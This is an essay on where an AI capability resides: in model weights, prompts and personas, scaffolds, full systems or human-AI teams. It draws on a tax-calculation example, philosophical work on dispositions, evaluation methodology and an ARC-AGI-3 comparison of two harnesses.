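# What a capability belongs to: model weights, prompted personas, scaffolded systems or human-AI teams

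## Models, scaffolds, personas and teams: the candidates for having a capability

In artificial intelligence, a capability is something that a machine, or a machine with people around it, can reliably do under stated conditions, such as translate a contract, find a flaw in a program or work out a tax bill. Researchers, companies and lawmakers mostly ascribe capabilities to models, the trained networks that companies release under names such as GPT-5 or Claude. But nobody uses a model on its own. A product that answers questions or carries out tasks also contains written instructions, software that assembles the model's input, tools such as a calculator or a web search, and sometimes several copies of the model working on one job. There is usually also a person using the product. The *bearer* of a capability is the thing it is ascribed to, and an AI product offers several candidates.

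Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, traced the habit of crediting the model to 2023, when large language models (networks trained on text) drew attention because they could translate or write code from a typed request alone. Developers came to see the model as the main ingredient of whatever they built. Zaharia and his co-authors thought this focus was already changing, because the best results increasingly came from systems with several components.

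### One tax bill, from the inside out

Suppose a freelance translator asks an assistant how much income tax she owes. In her fictional country, the first 10,000 of taxable income is tax-free, the next 30,000 is taxed at 20%, and anything above that is taxed at 40%. She earned 52,000 and has 4,000 of deductible expenses, so her taxable income is 48,000. She owes 6,000 on the middle band and 3,200 on the top 8,000, and the assistant correctly answers 9,200.

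The central part of the assistant is its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights and an architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, make up the *model*. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its only output is a score for each token that could come next. This can be written as f_θ(x₁, …, x_t) = (z₁, …, z_V), where θ stands for the weights, x₁ to x_t for the tokens so far, and z₁ to z_V for the scores of the V tokens in the vocabulary. No other part of the assistant can handle the question without the weights, but with the weights alone the translator would have only a large file on a disk.

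Two small pieces of software turn the model's scores into text. A tokenizer converts her typed question into token numbers and converts the output back into letters. A sampling rule picks each output token. It can always take the highest score or draw at random with probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where the temperature T is a setting that someone has to choose. When T is near zero, the rule almost always picks the top token; as T rises, it picks less likely tokens more often. The chosen token is added to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence until a stopping token is picked. The model couldn't receive the question without the tokenizer, and without the sampling rule it would produce many thousands of scores but no answer. If the rule draws at random, the same question can produce 9,200 on one run and a different answer on another.

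A model that has had only its first round of training, on raw text, continues documents. Given a tax question, it may well produce three more, as on a page of exercises. Further training makes it respond like a helpful assistant, and the firm behind the tax product adds a system prompt, a text placed at the start of every conversation: "You are a careful tax adviser. Ask about deductions before you calculate." *Random Thought on AI from someone in the REAL WORLD* (Sovich, 2025) compared such a text to a professor introducing himself by job, specialty and purpose. A model's *persona* is the character or role it presents, whether set by training or by a prompt. Without the system prompt, the default assistant remains. It may do the sums just as well but never ask about the expenses, and the bill then comes out at 10,800.

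Tax thresholds change from year to year, but the weights stay fixed. If the tax-free allowance was 9,000 when the developer gathered the training data, a model that works from its weights alone can get every step of the arithmetic right and still arrive at the wrong total, 9,600. Retrieval addresses this by having software search a store of current documents and paste the relevant passage into the input before the model runs. A calculator works similarly. The model outputs a request in an agreed format (multiply 8,000 by 0.4), and the surrounding program recognises it, does the multiplication, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Without a calculator, the model has to produce the digits from next-token scores. The instructions then matter again, because a prompt that asks for working leaves the 6,000 and the 3,200 in the text, where later tokens can depend on them.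 So one set of weights already yields at least three tax assistants, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally good at tax. One gives only a total, one writes out its steps, and one writes out its steps and sends the sums to a calculator.

So far the translator has supplied neat totals. If she hands over a folder of invoices instead, a single answer is not enough, and the software needs a loop. It runs the model, carries out the action requested in the output (such as opening the first invoice), appends the result and runs the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the job reaches a limit on time or cost. Such products are called agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or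 delegating tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Without the loop, the output would end in a request to open an invoice, and nothing would happen unless the translator opened the file and pasted in the contents herself.

The product may also run more than one *instance* of the model, meaning a running copy with its own conversation or task history. It might give one instance the invoices, a second the tax code, and a third the job of checking the other two's output for mistakes. All three run on identical weights but work from different text. Without the third instance, a misread invoice would go straight into the total.

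The translator knows that she used the new laptop half for private purposes, and she will probably notice if the bill is double last year's. If she forgets to mention a second job, the assistant is unlikely to find out. She and the assistant are a *human-AI team* when they work on the same task and what counts is their joint result, here the return that reaches the tax office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made this wider unit the object of its ARIA test programme, which moved the focus from the model to "the combined system of models and people" (NIST, 2024). Without her, the assistant can still produce a figure from the facts it has been given, but nobody who knows her affairs looks at it before it goes out.

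### Where the scaffold begins and ends

The *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software around a model that builds its input, keeps its memory, runs its tools and determines when the model stops. A *system* is a model together with its scaffold, tools and settings, as someone actually runs them.

Writers draw these boundaries in slightly different places. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, counts everything fixed other than the weights as scaffold, including the system prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. A persona is hard to place under either usage because it belongs partly to the scaffold, through the prompt, and partly to the weights, through training.

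We also need to distinguish the agent from the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the software that lets a model act and "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks, records the attempts and grades them. *SIA*, however, lists the grader among the agent's components. Where the line is drawn determines whether a failure counts against the agent. Suppose some code has to extract the figure 9,200 from a paragraph of prose and fails because of the comma. The agent failed if the code is part of it, but if the code is part of the test, then the test failed and the agent was right.

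### Why a bare model never sits a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, uses the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions in one of the simplest formats, multiple choice with four options. The questions and options are the same for everybody, but the evaluator still has to choose the wording of the prompt, whether to include a system message, the temperature, a rule for finding the chosen letter in the output, and a company to run the model on its servers. Common evaluation libraries differ in these choices. One from EleutherAI, a research group, sets the temperature to 0 by default for models it reaches over the internet. OpenAI's simple-evals library uses 0.5 and, for some models, adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant." The code for OpenAI's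 gpt-oss models uses 1.0. None of these settings is neutral, and the evaluator has to choose some settings to get an answer to score.

For agents, the choices also include the tools, the instructions for using them, and the computer environment in which the agent works. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and treats even the simplest use of a language model as a system with two parts, the model and an "elicitation protocol", the procedure that draws answers out of it.

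Results tables nevertheless list a score for each model. People have objected to this since at least 2024. In November of that year, Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and co-author of the 2024 piece on compound systems, gave a webinar titled *Large Language Models Get the Hype, but Compound Systems Are the Future of AI* (listed in Potts's *Selected talks*). El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, were still objecting that evaluation rests on assumptions from a "model-centric era" when people now use tool-using agents.

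A score can be written as s(m, c), where m is the model and c is the *background conditions*, meaning everything else the evaluator holds fixed (prompt, tools, time and budget). A table that lists scores only by model name omits c, and there are two defensible ways to produce one. An evaluator can use the same c for every model, so that the rows differ only in the model. Or each developer can look for the setup that best suits its own model, so that each row reports something close to the maximum of s(m, c) over the setups tried. These methods measure different quantities and can rank models differently, since a model that leads in a plain scaffold may gain little from an elaborate one. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but thinks that finding the limits of current ability requires using the leading commercial products. It also warns that tailoring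 the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test.

Readers often cannot tell which of the two quantities they are looking at. In notes on its own benchmark runs, Epoch AI observes that evaluators often do not report the prompt and temperature they used. Still, the custom of naming the model has some merit, because the same weights are used in many products, and a buyer who plans to write her own scaffold wants to know about the weights, which she cannot write herself.

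### Capability and performance

*Performance* is what happened on a particular occasion, such as the assistant returning 9,200 when the translator asked. A *capability* is what something can reliably do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so on that occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a machine-learning system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

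"Reliably" can refer to either of two probabilities that Anthropic distinguishes: the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the chance that all k succeed. If the tax assistant gets the bill right 75% of the time, then over three independent attempts the first is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and the second is 0.75³, about 42%. The first may be enough for a translator who can recognise a correct return, but a firm that files returns without reading them needs the second.

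Failure is also weak evidence that a capability is missing. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. Its example is a test that expects a script at a particular file location that wasn't given in the instructions.

A capability resembles what philosophers call a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands safely on the shelf. In *Capabilities*, Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) hold that capabilities are dispositions that someone has an interest in seeing exercised, and that groups can have them. If one infantryman can use GPS targeting equipment and another can fire surface-to-air missiles, together they can engage enemy aircraft.

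They also offer a test for telling a disposition from a mere role, which is whether gaining or losing it requires a physical change in the bearer. Steel that loses its ability to cut has changed physically, but an assistant professor doesn't change physically when someone signs the document that grants tenure. The test is related to the distinction between *intrinsic* properties, which every perfect duplicate of a thing shares, and *extrinsic* ones, which a duplicate in other surroundings could lack. The scores that a set of weights gives for a fixed input are more or less intrinsic to the model, while being the model inside the country's most popular tax product is extrinsic.

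An assistant that used to get a tax bill wrong might get it right once three worked examples are added to the prompt, even though its weights have not changed. By the test of Beverley and colleagues, it seems the weights cannot have gained a capability. Either they already had it and the examples brought it out, or it belongs to something that did change, such as the instance that now has the examples in its history. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* leaves open whether the procedure revealed an existing capability or the model picked up a new one on the spot. The practical worry there is that people will overestimate a model by crediting it with something that a clever procedure supplied.

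### What depends on the choice of bearer

The most visible use of capability evaluations is to rank models, and the rankings influence purchases. The notice for NIST's draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes evaluations that inform decisions about what AI to procure and how to implement it. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of explaining score differences an identification problem. When two models get different scores as agents, one may be better at the work, the harness may suit it better, or the test environment may have changed between runs. A firm that picks the higher-scoring model for its tax product and runs it in its own scaffold can rely on the score difference only if that model is better at the work.

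Other claims are about people, such as the claim that AI lets beginners do their own taxes or lets them do something dangerous. These claims concern *uplift*, the change in what given people achieve at a task when they have an AI system, compared with what the same kind of people achieve using other specified resources. A system's own abilities may not predict its uplift. If the tax office already runs a good online calculator, even a flawless assistant may give the translator almost no uplift, and it may give her none if she types in the wrong income. A mediocre assistant could still help a great deal if people would otherwise have only a blank form.

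Which layer a capability is assigned to largely determines whom a rule about it binds. A legislature that worries about false tax advice could put duties on the company that trained the weights, the firm that built the tax product around them, or the person who signs the return. The harm can also differ between these layers. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, uses fabrication as an example. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous product might send out the wrong refund. A rule about models covers a small number of developers, at a stage when nobody may have thought of the tax product yet, while a rule about systems covers that product and an enormous number of others, most of them made by firms that have never trained a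 model.

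## Philosophical accounts of what a capability belongs to

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that the key to his front door would lose the power to open that door if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself stayed the same. Jennifer McKitrick took up the example in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), where she argued that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings as well as on the thing. AI developers often change the software around a model. When a firm rewrites the scaffold of its tax assistant, the assistant may no longer read invoices, though its weights are the same. If capabilities have to be intrinsic, the model still has every capability it had before the rewrite.

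### The key, the boots and the defended city

Many philosophers, among them David Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar, have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) held that two things that are exactly alike in themselves, and subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagined a sorcerer who resolves to protect one glass from a production line by casting a spell the moment anything hits it. That glass wouldn't break if struck with a hammer. But the sorcerer hasn't done anything to it yet, and it is a perfect duplicate of the other glasses on the line, which are fragile. Lewis concluded that the glass is as fragile as the others, and that a disposition of the sorcerer keeps it safe.

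McKitrick held that a property is probably a disposition if it has enough of certain marks. One mark is a characteristic manifestation, as fragility has breaking, and another is that certain circumstances typically bring the manifestation about. A third is that a counterfactual, such as "it would break if a hammer hit it", is typically true of whatever has the property. A fourth is that people name the property in openly dispositional words. A key's power to open Shoemaker's door has all of these marks, yet a perfect duplicate of the key can lack that power.

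Weight is another of her examples, borrowed from Stephen Yablo. An astronaut's boots push a scale down about a sixth as far on the Moon as on Earth, though their mass stays the same. Vulnerability is a third example. A city that bombers could destroy stops being vulnerable to them when its government builds a perfect air defence outside the city limits, even though nothing inside the city has changed.

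One reply is that the key never had a disposition tied to one particular door. It had, and still has, the disposition to open locks of a certain shape, and "able to open Shoemaker's door" was a roundabout description of that disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes this reply to Molnar and adds that Shoemaker didn't think the phrase picked out a genuine property. McKitrick rejected the reply because, after the locksmith's visit, the key still opens locks of the old shape but no longer opens the door, so the two phrases can't name the same property.

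She also considered the objection that the real disposition is something intrinsic underneath, such as the mass of the boots or the brick of the city. There usually is something intrinsic underneath, but the boots still have a weight as well as a mass. Another objection is that weight and vulnerability are not natural properties of the sort that belong in a basic science. That would also rule out fragility, since some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules.

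In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) argues that McKitrick's position is inconsistent. McKitrick agrees with David Armstrong that a glass can be brittle even if it never breaks. Park argues that, by the same reasoning, a key keeps its disposition to open a door when the lock is changed, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. A defended city likewise stays vulnerable, because bombs would destroy it if the defences were gone. Park also argues that both dispositions reduce to the atomic structure of their bearers, and that Ockham's razor can remove extrinsic dispositions because they explain nothing.

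Park's counterfactual is too easy to satisfy. Any key would open Shoemaker's door if someone first fitted a matching lock, so every key would have the disposition to open every door. Similarly, almost any model would solve almost any task if someone first built enough software around it. Park also claims that McKitrick calls extrinsic dispositions causally inert, but in the passage he quotes, she says only that we can't explain how they could be causes by identifying them with intrinsic properties.

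In his last argument, Park imagines a universe that contains only a piece of glass. The glass is surely fragile, and he thinks McKitrick has to deny this because that universe contains no circumstances in which the glass could break. But McKitrick asks what circumstances *would* break the glass, and a hammer blow would, whether or not any hammers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with her on the main point and treats the intrinsic thesis as false.

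### Naming the scaffold

For AI models, exact wording resolves much of this dispute. Take a task T, a scaffold S and a pass mark r, and let s(m, c) again be the score of model m under background conditions c. "The model solves T with scaffold S" then means that s(m, S) ≥ r. If S is one exact piece of software, with its prompt, tools and budget, every perfect duplicate of the model has this property, including an unused copy on a disk. So the property can be intrinsic to the weights and architecture even though S lies outside them, just as the disposition to open locks of a certain shape is intrinsic to the key.

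"The model solves T in whatever scaffold it now has" is a different claim, meaning that s(m, c_now) ≥ r, where c_now depends on the copy and the date. This property is extrinsic, like the power to open Shoemaker's door, because duplicates in different products can differ in it and a copy can lose it from one day to the next. A bare claim that a model "can file a tax return" could be either kind. A buyer who intends to run the model in her own software needs to know S and how close it is to what she plans to build. A customer of the finished product doesn't need to know S, but the claim may stop being true after the next update.

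S can be hard to name exactly. If S includes a live web search, naming the search engine doesn't determine what it returns, and a model that succeeded last month may have relied on a page that has since disappeared. An evaluator can save the pages for reuse, but then the claim is about the saved pages, not live search. Even an exact name doesn't establish how much of the work the model did. If S contains a program that solves T more or less unaided, a great many models will have the intrinsic property of solving T with S.

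### Results that two things produce together

C. B. Martin, whose work Lewis was developing, often stressed that dispositions can come in pairs. Lewis's example is a coloured disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if the two came together. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the system of Lewis and disc is disposed to respond when they come together. Lewis thought that in a straightforward case it doesn't matter which description we use.

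It does matter when the meeting changes one of the partners. Saul Kripke imagined "killer yellow", a shade that would instantly kill anyone who saw it because of some quirk in our neural wiring, so nobody would ever have the sensation of seeing it. Lewis held that a disc of this colour can still be disposed to produce that sensation, because the disposition is to affect people as they would be if seeing the disc hadn't changed them.

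The tax assistant's use of a calculator depends on a pair of this kind. The model is disposed to send a request in a set format when a multiplication comes up, and the surrounding program is disposed to answer it. While the two fit together, an engineer can credit the model with using a calculator or the system with doing arithmetic, and both descriptions predict the same tax bills. If an update makes the program reject the model's format, the system loses its disposition, but the model keeps its own and would use a calculator again with any other program that accepts the format. Several instances working on one job also form such partnerships, and the group may have abilities that no member has.

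### Otto's notebook

Martin and Lewis treat a mind and an object it interacts with as two things, but Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that they are sometimes one. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

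Their argument relies on what is now called the parity principle. If we would readily call a process part of thinking when it happens inside the head, then it is also part of thinking when it happens outside. By that principle, every library and phone book could be part of someone's mind, so they listed features that make Otto's notebook special. Otto always has it and rarely acts without consulting it. He can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically when he finds it. They added, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted the information in the past and that it is in the notebook because he did.

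Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that a thing can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a calculation, but the pencil isn't doing any mathematics. They also thought that notebooks are the wrong sort of thing to contain beliefs. Ink marks have meaning only because people have conventions for reading them, while thoughts, in their view, don't depend on such conventions. Human memory also has quirks that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

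An AI agent that keeps a file of notes comes close to Otto's case. The agent writes the entries itself, and the scaffold pastes the file into every new input, where the model continues from it as from any other text. If someone deletes the file, the agent stops getting the invoices right. *Map Users and Mapmakers*, a 2026 paper on what we can conclude about a model's understanding from its learned representations, cautions that such a failure does not show that the memory performed the task, since the memory may only be something the agent needs in order to use the capacity.

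The parity argument can't extend the *model*, because a model is by definition its weights and architecture, and a file of notes is neither. Otto can extend into his notebook because nobody defined a person as a brain. If Clark and Chalmers are right about cases like this, the thing that remembers the invoices is either the instance together with its file or the whole system. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the file is only a tool. Both sides could agree about which invoices the agent will get right, so more tests won't settle the dispute. An evaluator who has to attribute a score needs a rule for drawing the boundary.

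### The model as a function and everything else as conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core function, the step from tokens to scores. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling rule, the system prompt, the content filters and the tools as background conditions. They compare these to the lighting in a room where Kevin has to tell Ming vases from forgeries, which affects how well he does but isn't part of him. In defense of this boundary, they point out that evaluators routinely vary the scaffolding while taking themselves to be testing one model. Even the tokenizer can be changed. In one experiment they cite, a different way of cutting the input into tokens significantly improved language models' performance on a set of abstract puzzles.

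They regard the choice as largely conventional and offer a rule for making it, which they call the "fixed point" perspective. Under this rule, it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in all evaluations of that model. They add that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls together, seems to amount to a change of architecture and so to create a new model.

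The rule fits what evaluators do, but it makes the boundary depend on who is testing, so two groups can use the same name for different things. Engineers at the tax firm can change the system prompt, so for them it is a condition. Outside researchers who reach the assistant only through its website get the same hidden prompt every time, so the rule counts the prompt as part of the model.

I also doubt that the remark about complex scaffolds follows from the rule.

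If a team tries ten scaffolds on the same weights in a week, it is varying the scaffold, so by the rule the scaffold should stay outside the model, however complex it is. The weights and scaffold together can be called a "system", which avoids having two models with the same weights.

Harding and Sharadin then ask what it takes for a model to have a capability. A simple answer is that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. They think most practitioners work with something like this, and that it is too generous. Kevin may have memorised which of the test vases are Ming, in which case he will sort them perfectly and know nothing about forgeries. A model with instructions to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right. So they add a condition. A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions c in which the following holds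 reliably across the test questions:

*if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.*

The "if" clause serves the same purpose as "if it tries", without assuming that models have intentions. Their behavioural test for it is that the output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stay the same when the input changes in ways that don't. Changing 23 to 24 should make a model that is adding output 58, while the model instructed to output 57 will still output 57. If the model was instead told to give a random number between 50 and 60 and happened to output 57, writing "plus" instead of "+" will probably change its output.

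To apply the definition, an evaluator decides what counts as success, generates many questions and runs the model on them under several sets of conditions. She then uses a test she chose in advance to discard outputs that don't count as attempts. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as fewer attempts remain. This matters because a model that makes no attempts under some conditions will also have no failures under them.

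The definition separates having an ability from showing it. Suppose a content filter blocks all the hate speech that a model generates. The system of model and filter can't produce hate speech, but under this definition the model keeps its general ability to do so and lacks only a "deployment-specific" one. McKitrick's defended city has the same structure, and both sides of that dispute can be partly right here. The general ability survives the filter, as Park would expect, while the deployment-specific ability depends on the model's surroundings, as McKitrick would expect.

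This account treats prompts similarly. Worked examples in a prompt help make the model attempt the intended task, while a request to write out the steps raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Neither gives the model a new capability. So if three worked examples get the tax assistant to calculate a bill correctly, the model could already do it, provided it isn't just copying from the examples. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changes the weights, and on this account the result is a different model.

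Harding and Sharadin therefore prefer to compare models using the best setup for each, rather than one setup for all, since a prompt that suits one model may hamper another. They count only conditions in which the model attempts the task, which excludes a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat. Liang and colleagues had deliberately kept prompts the same across models in HELM, their 2022 evaluation framework, because they considered prompts a form of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that claims about models need to be kept separate from claims about what a user can do with a model, and they leave the latter for separate work.

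Excluding trick prompts makes this procedure much safer, but the search for the best conditions has no natural end. A developer with a thousand times another's budget will probably find a better prompt for its own model, and that prompt may not be a trick. Comparing the models then partly measures how thoroughly each developer searched. Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests an alternative. On their view, a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. Applied to models, this view would favour a model that does well in most reasonable scaffolds over one that excels in a single scaffold that took months to find. But someone would have to decide which scaffolds are reasonable and how much each one counts, and the same difficulty arises with the cases in Manley and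 Wasserman's account.

### A language model with a chess engine

Suppose a language model plays chess badly, and a developer connects it to a chess engine, a program that plays better than any human. When someone asks for a move, the model writes out the position in standard notation and the scaffold sends it to the engine. The scaffold then adds the engine's move to the model's input, and the model repeats it. The system plays superb chess. Harding and Sharadin's account treats tools as background conditions, and a model needs only one suitable set of conditions to have a capability. The account therefore seems to imply that the model can play superb chess, and always could.

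Their test also applies to this case, though they don't discuss it. The answer changes if someone moves a knight in the position, because the engine returns a different move, but stays the same if someone asks "What should White play?" instead of "What is White's best move?" Seen from outside, then, the output passes both parts of the test. The model that outputs 57 on command fails because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers, whereas here the answer depends on the board as the test requires, though it does so through the engine.

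The test works better at the boundary of the core function. The engine's reply is part of that function's input, so an evaluator can replace a winning move in the reply with a legal one that loses the queen, without changing the position. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a change to the input that does not change the question is irrelevant to the task, so a model directed at finding good moves should give the same answer as before. A model that repeats the blunder fails the test, and its output is better explained as relaying whatever the engine returns.

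There is a complication, because they allow only changes that the model could meet in the setting where people will use it. If the engine never blunders there, the tampered reply is out of bounds and the model passes again. What it has in that case is a deployment-specific ability. Kevin could have one too, if he worked for an auctioneer who only ever showed him vases he had memorised. That seems to me the right verdict on the model as well:

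 it can supply strong moves in that product, it has no general ability to find them, and it will stop supplying them on the day the developer disconnects the engine.

Tampering with a tool's reply is a test that requires judgment. If an evaluator changes the tax threshold in a passage that the retrieval software has pasted in, the assistant *should* get a different total, because the threshold is one of its inputs. So she has to decide whether the tool has supplied part of the question or the answer itself. *Map Users and Mapmakers* distinguishes between outside resources that provide a finished result, resources that preserve something the model produced, and resources that carry out part of the inference. The chess engine provides a finished move, the agent's notes preserve its own output, and the calculator does part of the inference. A harder case is a model that has only a programming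 tool and uses it to write its own chess program. The running program does nearly all the calculation, but the model wrote every line of it, so it would be odd to give the model no credit for the moves.

The engine example closely resembles the Hater of Styrofoam, a case from the philosophy of dispositions that Lewis invented and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater, who is within earshot, comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, yet it doesn't seem fragile. Lewis argued that fragile things break through a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't include the Hater. Choi responded that the dish is disposed to break when struck with the Hater nearby, but not when struck in his absence.

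On Choi's approach, it is true that the model produces strong moves with this engine and that it doesn't without it. Lewis's approach gives a reason not to shorten this to "the model can play chess", since the engine calculated the move. The direct and standard process is less clear for a language model than for a glass, because models now routinely write out long workings and run code before they answer.

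The model does contribute something, since it has to recognise a request for a move, write down the position without mistakes and report the reply. Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, would almost never send the engine a usable request, although a short script could do the whole job. If the developer sells the model and engine as one product, and everyone evaluates it with the engine attached, then under the fixed-point rule the engine is part of the thing under test. The combined system plays superb chess by its own working, and if the engine started to blunder, the fault would be in the system itself.

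## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

A chess engine gives a language model moves the model couldn't have found itself, but a harness can also change a score greatly just by controlling how much of its own earlier text the model can read. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

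### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. The player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open later.

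The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Suppose a strong but not exceptional human tester finished a level in h actions, and the AI finished it in a actions. The AI's score for the level is then min((h/a)², 1.15). An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, an AI that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 7%, even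 though it solved half the levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or run a program between two moves without lowering its score.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level on their first attempt. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored lower, at 48%.

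The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games used for commercial models' official scores, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

### What the model can read before each move

Many current models write private reasoning before each reply, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much of it they write. The two harnesses handle this reasoning differently.

Suppose a model works out in its private reasoning that one key rotates a bridge, and that it should press the key twice before crossing, but its reply contains only the key press. In the *Standard harness*, the next input contains the new board and a record of earlier moves and replies, but not the private reasoning, so the model has to work out the bridge again. It can keep a plan by writing it into the reply, and the system prompt warns it that "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". Each structured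 reply can contain only one action, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, so the model faces this problem on every move.

According to OpenAI's July 2026 description, the official harness also discards the oldest messages, including the boards in them, once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 boards fit. An early note remains only if the model copies it into a later reply.

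The *Provider Adapter harness* keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction: when the conversation gets too long, the provider's software summarises the history and continues from the summary. ARC Prize doesn't enable code execution or web search by default in either harness. Both harnesses use the same weights and differ only in the sequence of tokens they feed into them.

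### From the March launch to the September scores

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2%. OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling because Sol had already finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI staff looked through Sol's attempts and saw the model spend a long time on each action and make little progress.

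OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Astra's results followed on 3 September. ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

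| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

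Astra scored higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness at every level of effort, by 36 points at maximum and by about 80 at low. With no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Each figure comes from a single run, because ARC Prize's testing policy is not to average across runs, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain six gaps this large between the harnesses, all in the same direction.

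The adapter was also cheaper in every row. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. All twelve runs exceeded the testing policy's $10,000 limit for a semi-private run.

Oddly, Astra scored higher in the Standard column with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). The reason may be that a model with no private reasoning has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of that work in private text, which is lost by the next move. This would fit OpenAI's diagnosis, but it is a guess from two runs.

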